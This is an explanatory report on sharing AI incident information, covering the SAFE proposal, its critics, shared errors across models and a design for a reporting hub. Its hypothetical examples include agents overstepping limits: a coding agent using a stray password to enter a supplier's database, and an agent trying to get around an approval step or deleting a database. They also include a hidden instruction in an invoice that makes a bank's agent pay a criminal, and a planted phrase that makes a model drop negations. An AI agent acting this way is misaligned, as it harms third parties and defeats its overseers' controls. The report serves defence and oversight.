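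After an incident, members would keep nine categories of evidence, including the agent's prompts, a step-by-step record of what it did, the tools it used, its permissions, and any human approvals of its actions. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared this record to an aircraft's flight recorder. The record comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to tools and can monitor what the agent does. A deployer that runs its own harness will have most of this evidence, but one that rents a finished agent may have to ask the vendor for it.

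Suppose a software company discovers on Monday, March 1, that its coding agent used a stray password to open a payment provider's database, which contained records of the software company's customers. If the clock starts on the day of discovery, the deadlines that Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe would work like this:

| Step | Deadline | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the payment provider | As soon as possible | March 1, ideally |
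| Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours | Thursday, March 4 |
| Send SAFE a first confidential report | Four business days | Friday, March 5 |
| Publish a preliminary report, where appropriate | 30 days | March 31 |
| Report on fixes | 90 days | May 30 |

Four business days is much shorter than the 15 days California normally allows frontier developers, and SAFE would also cover deployers. The deadlines would have helped in a case like the Medicare breach, where OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, but they would do little for an incident that nobody has noticed.

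SAFE would analyze the reports for recurring failures. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), reviews would cover the whole system, including the model, its safeguards, the monitoring and the people who run it. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for other organizations to reuse. If the agent got in through a stray password, for example, SAFE might publish a rule that detects agents using credentials nobody gave them. A deployer could apply the rule without knowing who reported the incident.

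In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. SAFE does not appear to have started taking reports since then.

### Objections to SAFE

SAFE gives members no legal immunity. The drafters wrote that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights." TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a blog post from a company that builds AI agents, points out that a plaintiff's lawyer can therefore demand in discovery the records a member keeps to help others learn. In the example, the payment provider could ask for the agent's full log and use it to sue the software company.

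The alliance is relying on security teams' existing habit of sharing information. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But Nvidia helped write the proposal, and companies that dislike it may not have joined. Security teams are also used to sharing news of attacks on their own organizations, whereas under SAFE a company would often be admitting that its own agent had attacked someone else.

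The added legal risk is probably small after a serious break-in, because a company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve the evidence anyway. The risk is larger for near misses, where no one may have known there was anything to sue about. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 might protect some reports, if Congress keeps it in force, but it is unclear whether it covers a company's account of its own agent's behavior. Even if a report were protected, the payment provider could still sue over the break-in itself. SAFE would leave existing contracts in force, so a vendor's gag clause could still bind a deployer.

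Another criticism is that SAFE has no public body in the role that NASA plays for pilots. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official, notes in the CircleID essay that governments would be only observers and that the draft includes no international public institution. Whoever runs the exchange will decide what counts as an incident and which evidence matters. He compares this to the internet's address system, which the United States handed to a private body in 1998 and which did not gain international legitimacy until 2016.

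The Linux Foundation says that SAFE would have independent governance and that no single vendor or part of the industry would control its findings. Accascina does not want to turn SAFE into an intergovernmental body, because companies can build faster. The essay instead proposes that bodies such as the OECD help define incidents and distribute lessons, without a veto or access to confidential reports. This would give SAFE more legitimacy, but a deployer might still distrust the people who read its report. A bank might hesitate to send an agent's logs to an exchange whose reviewers include employees of security companies that sell to its rivals. The final rules on who can read reports will matter more to the bank than which organizations have observer status.

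OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when it published the draft, and *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) lists Google as also absent at launch. Their absence matters because only these companies can repair their models. SAFE would still be of some use without them because it would cover proprietary models as well as open ones. A deployer could report an incident involving Claude or ChatGPT, and SAFE could notify the developer even if it was not a member. But the developer would have no duty under SAFE to reply, and it might not share its own incidents.

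A reader of Accascina's essay objected that air traffic controllers can see a plane stray off course even if the pilot never reports it, but nobody can monitor AI agents this way, so SAFE would depend on what companies volunteer. Accascina agreed but replied that SAFE would at least offer "a common system of record, rather than no system at all." Deployers and victims could supply some of the missing information. Hugging Face, for example, caught its intruder before OpenAI knew about it.

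SAFE's lessons might also stay among its members. Companies would publish a preliminary report only "when appropriate," and legal or security concerns could delay it. Accascina worries that embarrassment will come to count as a security concern, and proposes making lessons public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that are open to review. The company involved could correct errors but would not decide alone whether publication was safe. This seems right for deployers in particular, because a small clinic is unlikely to join SAFE and would have to rely on what SAFE publishes.

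TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* argues that the required evidence will determine which incidents the exchange recognizes. If a deployer has no log of what its agent did, SAFE may have nothing to analyze. SAFE could reduce this problem by accepting incomplete first reports. Deployers could rarely write a complete report in four business days anyway.

### Wrong outputs and security events

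Most deployers will see far more wrong answers than break-ins. On the available descriptions, the two exchanges would probably treat common kinds of failure as follows:

| Failure | AI-ISAC | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent breaks into a supplier's database | Probably covered | Covered |
| A hidden instruction in an invoice makes a bank's agent pay a criminal | Covered | Unclear, unless the agent also enters another system or exposes data |
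| A bank's agent tries to get around an approval step, and software blocks it | Unclear | Perhaps, as a near miss |
| A coding agent deletes a database it had permission to change | Probably not | Unclear |
| An AI scribe invents a dose | No | Probably not |
| A sepsis model gets worse because the patients have changed | No | Probably not |

The AI-ISAC's purpose is limited to security threats, so the last two cases are easy to judge, but SAFE's scope is less clear. The Linux Foundation wrote broadly about "AI operational failures," and SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) lists "agent misbehavior" alongside security incidents. But every event on SAFE's list of required reports involves unauthorized access, exposed information or probing. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* describes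 the aim as turning incidents into threat intelligence, which would not meet the needs of a hospital whose AI scribe makes a mistake.

SAFE is only a draft, so the alliance could still widen its scope. The wider scope would require different evidence and deadlines. A reviewer could not tell from a log of tools and permissions that a dose was wrong, and would need the recording of the visit and the note. If a hospital system's scribe writes 10,000 notes a day and invents a dose in one of every 2,000, the hospital system would have to file five reports a day, each within four business days. A monthly count of these errors, sent with the total number of notes, would make more sense, with a separate report when the rate jumps or a patient is hurt.

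If SAFE keeps its present scope, banks and law firms will still lack an equivalent of ECRI.

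## How a network for frontier models could work

A body that did for banks and law firms what ECRI does for hospitals would probably hear mostly about frontier models. Reports about these models are harder to handle than reports about a sepsis tool, for four reasons:

- One model serves hospitals, banks and law firms that belong to no common network.
- The developer can change the model without notice.
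- The same prompt can produce different answers, so an error may not reappear when somebody checks for it.
- A detailed report may teach an attack.

Copies of one model also tend to fail together, which makes each warning more useful. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model made such similar errors that their combined forecasts were about as informative as those of 1.4 independent forecasters.

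### Errors that different models share

A deployer that hears of a fault may want to switch to another developer's model, or have a second model check the first. This may help less than expected, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more closely matched mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

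Voting among models doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it with the same mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

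These figures partly reflect wrong answers that would tempt almost any model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this by checking how often other models gave the same wrong answers. On its scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the most agreement possible. The pairs of models that wrote most alike averaged 0.17, and the pairs that wrote least alike averaged 0.09. So models share mistakes more often than chance would produce, but the uncorrected figures overstate how much. A second model may be a better check on the first if it writes very differently.

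Choosing a model from a different developer may not be enough to get that difference. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same trading decisions to make and found that more capable models behaved more alike, whether or not they had the same developer. However, the study compared only 21 pairs of models, and Kim and colleagues found slightly more agreement between models from the same developer.

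All of these studies measured lasting weaknesses. A bug that one developer introduces in an update is unlikely to appear in its rivals' models at the same time. A network should therefore test the alternatives before it advises anyone to switch.

### Who reports, and what they report

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They sorted the systems by seven features:

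- the goal;
- who reports, and to whom;
- the type of incident;
- how close it came to harm;
- whether reporting is voluntary;
- who knows the reporter's identity; and
- what happens afterward.

Wei and Heim mostly considered reports to bodies that oversee AI and did not cover sharing between companies, so their findings apply to a peer network only by analogy.

Researchers found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because people don't volunteer reports to someone who may fine them. A peer network can't punish anyone, so it should focus on learning and leave accountability to regulators and courts.

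A network that took reports from employees, vendors and the public as well as member organizations would learn of more faults than one limited to members, but its records would be worse and it would have more sorting to do. Wei and Heim favor wide coverage. They cite a European poll in which 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. Similarly, a clinic will probably complain to the company that sold it an AI scribe, so such vendors should be able to report too.

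The network should collect reports of near misses as well as harm, because near misses are much more common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. But a network that asked for every odd output would get more reports than it could read. It could ask only for errors that might have caused harm if somebody had acted on them, and only when that kind of error is new, has become much more common or has hurt someone.

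The exact wording of a reporting rule matters. When some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, companies left thefts unreported even when the thief had also taken the encryption key.

### Who holds the reports

Members might be wary of a network run by a developer, which has a product to protect, or by a regulator, which can punish them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society, recommends a dedicated body, such as an AI-ISAC, to cover AI-specific failures as well as attacks. Such a body would see every report, but it would have to win the trust of hospitals, banks and law firms from scratch.

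A small hub that draws on the existing networks might be cheaper. ECRI, the financial ISAC and similar bodies would collect reports from their own members and send them to the hub with names removed. The hub would look for matches across industries and run tests. Pesticide reporting in the United States works somewhat like this, with local and state systems passing information up to the national level. Hospitals could also keep the legal privilege they get by reporting to a PSO.

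But each handoff takes time, and the hub can match reports only if everyone uses the same fields. US cybersecurity is a bad example to follow because, by Wei and Heim's count, it has at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them overlapping, across 22 federal agencies.

### Voluntary reports and named reporters

US railroads tried to copy aviation's voluntary system and had NASA run it. Only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI developers, who compete intensely. Deployers may be more willing because they would usually be reporting another company's product, but nobody has tested this across industries.

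Governments can require reports without punishing the people who send them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to EU aviation rules that combine mandatory and voluntary reporting and remove names from the reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that companies could earn liability protection or credit with regulators for disclosing near misses.

A peer network can offer neither, but it could require its members to answer within a day when the hub asks whether anyone else has seen a fault in a model they use. Confirming a fault is less embarrassing than being the first to report it, and takes less work.

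Anonymous reports protect people best, but the hub can't ask an anonymous reporter about settings. Open reports let members call each other but discourage some of them from reporting. For most reports, the best compromise is probably confidentiality, where only the collecting body knows the reporter's name. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports, so confidentiality would work better with a safe harbor.

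Members also need to hear what came of their reports, or they may leave, as some railroads did. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends laws to ensure that developers plan and carry out fixes and that the lessons reach other companies. Although a peer network can't order developers to fix a problem, it can test whether a fix worked.

### A minimal report

The OECD has already designed a general form for AI incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) narrows 88 possible items from four existing sources to 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

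The framework is meant to help policymakers find risky systems and compare countries. A deployer that wants to know whether its own system has the same fault needs other facts, most of which the OECD makes optional or leaves out:

| Minimal report | Example | In the OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The model's name, "latest" version, reached through a cloud provider | Optional |
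| Date and time | Tuesday, 10:40 a.m. | Date only, optional |
| Task | Summarizing notes of more than 20 pages | Broad categories, optional |
| Settings | Standard instructions, no changes this month | No field |
| How someone noticed | A nurse compared the summary with the notes | No field |
| Rough number of uses | About 400 long summaries since Sunday | No field; "breadth of deployment" is the closest |
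| Whether it repeats | Not in three tries | Steps to reproduce, optional |
| Harm or near miss | Near miss | Severity and harm type, both mandatory |

"Don't know" should be an acceptable answer to any of these. A report with no version can still match another by date and task.

The two forms are compatible because the OECD lets others make more items mandatory. The hub could fill in the OECD's remaining items when it sends a case to a public database. It would have to be careful with supporting material, because the obvious evidence in this example is a patient's medical notes.

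### Rerunning the model

The hub can check a report by running the same task on the same version, but a few runs can miss a rare fault. If a fault appears in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Tieman and Markou asked each model every question five times because answers vary. Five runs would have about a 2.5% chance of catching a fault that appears once in 200 runs. The hub would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of catching it.

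The hub also needs to know how often models normally make such errors, since any model may occasionally drop a "not." It could run a standard set of documents through the major models every Sunday and compare the new results with the old ones. If a developer still offers the earlier version of a model, the hub can test both versions on the same day.

Software can do much of the scoring, but a language model shouldn't do it alone. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts mistakes that it would also make. If the hub writes the test documents, it knows where every "not" belongs. Staff can read the doubtful summaries.

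Invented documents also protect customers' data. The hospital only has to describe the error, which it can do without sharing the patient's notes. Sending logs with the names removed would be riskier because people can sometimes work out identities from such data, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes.

The hub's account may not get the same software as the hospital's. In 2025, one of Anthropic's bugs barely affected customers who used Claude through Google's cloud. If the hub finds nothing, it can send its documents to the hospital, which runs the model on them in its own account and returns only the counts.

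*Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that reports use fixed categories instead of free text, with each category broad enough to contain a fair number of cases. It also recommends giving more detail to people who need to reproduce the fault than to the public. But broad categories can hide a pattern. If the form offers only "wrong summary," nobody will see that the summaries always leave out the word "not." Adding one line of free text that only the hub can read would solve most of this problem.

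### A fault from first report to public lesson

Suppose a developer updates a hosted model, and the new version drops a negation from about one long summary in 200. The network could respond like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 2:00 a.m. | The developer releases the update under the same model name |
| Tuesday, 10:40 a.m. | A nurse sees that a summary tells a patient to take ibuprofen, while the notes say not to |
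| Tuesday, 11:30 a.m. | The hospital sends a minimal report |
| Tuesday, 1:00 p.m. | The hub finds no match and asks members that use the model to look for missing negations |
| Wednesday, 9:15 a.m. | A law firm replies that a summary says a tenant may sublet, while the lease says the tenant may not |
| Wednesday, 10:00 a.m. | The hub starts running 2,000 invented documents through the model |
| Wednesday, 1:00 p.m. | It finds 11 dropped negations, compared with one on Sunday |
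| Wednesday, 2:00 p.m. | The hub notifies the developer and sends half of the test documents |
| Wednesday, 4:00 p.m. | The hub alerts all members |
| Thursday, 1:00 p.m. | The developer confirms the cause and withdraws the update |
| Thursday, 5:00 p.m. | A new run finds one dropped negation, and the hub tells members |
| Four weeks later | The hub publishes the lesson without naming the hospital or the law firm |

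The alert goes out a little over 28 hours after the first report. If members produce 20,000 long summaries a day, each day of delay adds about 100 that contain the error.

In the alert, the hub names the model and the task, and asks members to check important summaries against the originals, including summaries made since Sunday's clean test. On Wednesday the hub also ran its documents through two rival models and found no increase, so it can tell members that switching should help. Once the developer confirms when it released and withdrew the update, the hub can tell members exactly which summaries to recheck.

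The developer gets two hours to correct mistakes in the alert but can't block it. The hub keeps half the documents to itself so it can tell whether the developer fixed the fault in general or only on the examples it received.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* asks whether a failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many. The hub could record the fault once and attach every report to it, so members can see how many sites it affected and how often it happened.

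The public lesson would give the cause, if the developer shares it, and the kind of test that would have caught the fault. Other developers could add such a test before their next release.

The timetable depends heavily on the nurse comparing the summary with the notes. If nobody does, the first warning might come from the hub's own test the following Sunday, and only if the test documents contain enough negations. Automated monitoring also misses some failures. *Open Problems* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

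### False alarms and attacks

Some reports will turn out to describe local mistakes. Perhaps the hospital told the model to write shorter summaries, and the model began cutting words that mattered. The hub could check this by running its documents through the model with and without the hospital's instructions.

Chance can also produce a false alarm. If one dropped negation in 2,000 documents is normal, the hub might send an alert only when it finds five or more in a test of that size. Chance alone would produce five or more about once in 270 tests, which is about one false alarm every three months at 100 tests a month. If a model dropped negations ten times as often as normal, the rule would miss the fault about 3% of the time.

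The hub could label each warning as unconfirmed, matched at a second site, or reproduced. A hospital that uses summaries to prescribe drugs might want to receive all warnings, while a marketing firm might want only those that have been reproduced. If a warning turns out to be wrong, the hub should send a correction to everyone who received it.

Suppose instead that the tests reveal a phrase that makes the model drop negations whenever a document contains it. Somebody could plant the phrase in a contract. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that reporting systems need a clear way to move such a case from safety staff to security staff. The security staff have to weigh the value of a warning against what it would teach attackers, which depends partly on how many attackers already know about the phrase.

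The hub could withhold the phrase until the developer fixes the model, and meanwhile tell members to have a person read any contract from outside. It would also have to protect its own files.

### Small deployers

A clinic with six employees won't test a model on 2,000 documents. It needs a form that takes ten minutes, a person to call, and alerts that recommend one specific precaution. Its software vendor could fill in the version and settings automatically, or file the report for the clinic.

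Gekker and colleagues suggest charging membership fees and expecting members to contribute, partly to prevent free riding. Small deployers should probably be exempt from both, since an extra reader costs the hub almost nothing.

### When the hub should tell a regulator

The hub would rarely have a legal duty to report, because current rules mostly put that duty on developers, manufacturers and deployers. But it should tell reporters when they may have such a duty. The hospital, for example, would have one if the patient had died after taking the ibuprofen and the summarizer counted as a medical device.

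The network should also decide in advance when it will itself report to an authority, because members would feel betrayed if it decided only after they had shared a failure. It could reasonably do so in response to a court order or other legal requirement, evidence of a serious crime, or an immediate danger to life that an alert to members can't contain. In the last case, the hub could usually describe the danger without naming the reporter. The near miss at the hospital would not meet any of these conditions.

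### What people have tried

Most parts of this design exist somewhere, but no network appears to have combined them for frontier models:

| Part | Where people have tried it | For frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A confidential custodian | Aviation and US hospitals | ECRI accepts reports of AI errors in health care; other industries seem to have no equivalent |
| Matching reports from many sites | Registries of implants and other devices | Proposed |
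| Alerts within hours or days | ISACs, for attacks | Proposed for ordinary errors |
| A common form | FLARE-AI, as a demo; the OECD has published its framework | Early |
| Repeated runs to confirm an error | Researchers, on benchmarks | Proposed as a service to deployers |
| Sharing counts and keeping the data | Hospitals that tested sepsis and X-ray tools | Proposed |
| A duty to answer the hub's questions | No known example | Proposed |

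A pilot could start with a drill. A dozen hospitals, banks and law firms that use the same model would agree that one of them will report an invented fault within the next three months. The hub would label the case as a drill when it contacts anyone else. It would then measure how long members take to answer its question, how soon the alert reaches the person who can switch the model off, and in how many organizations the alert never leaves the security inbox.
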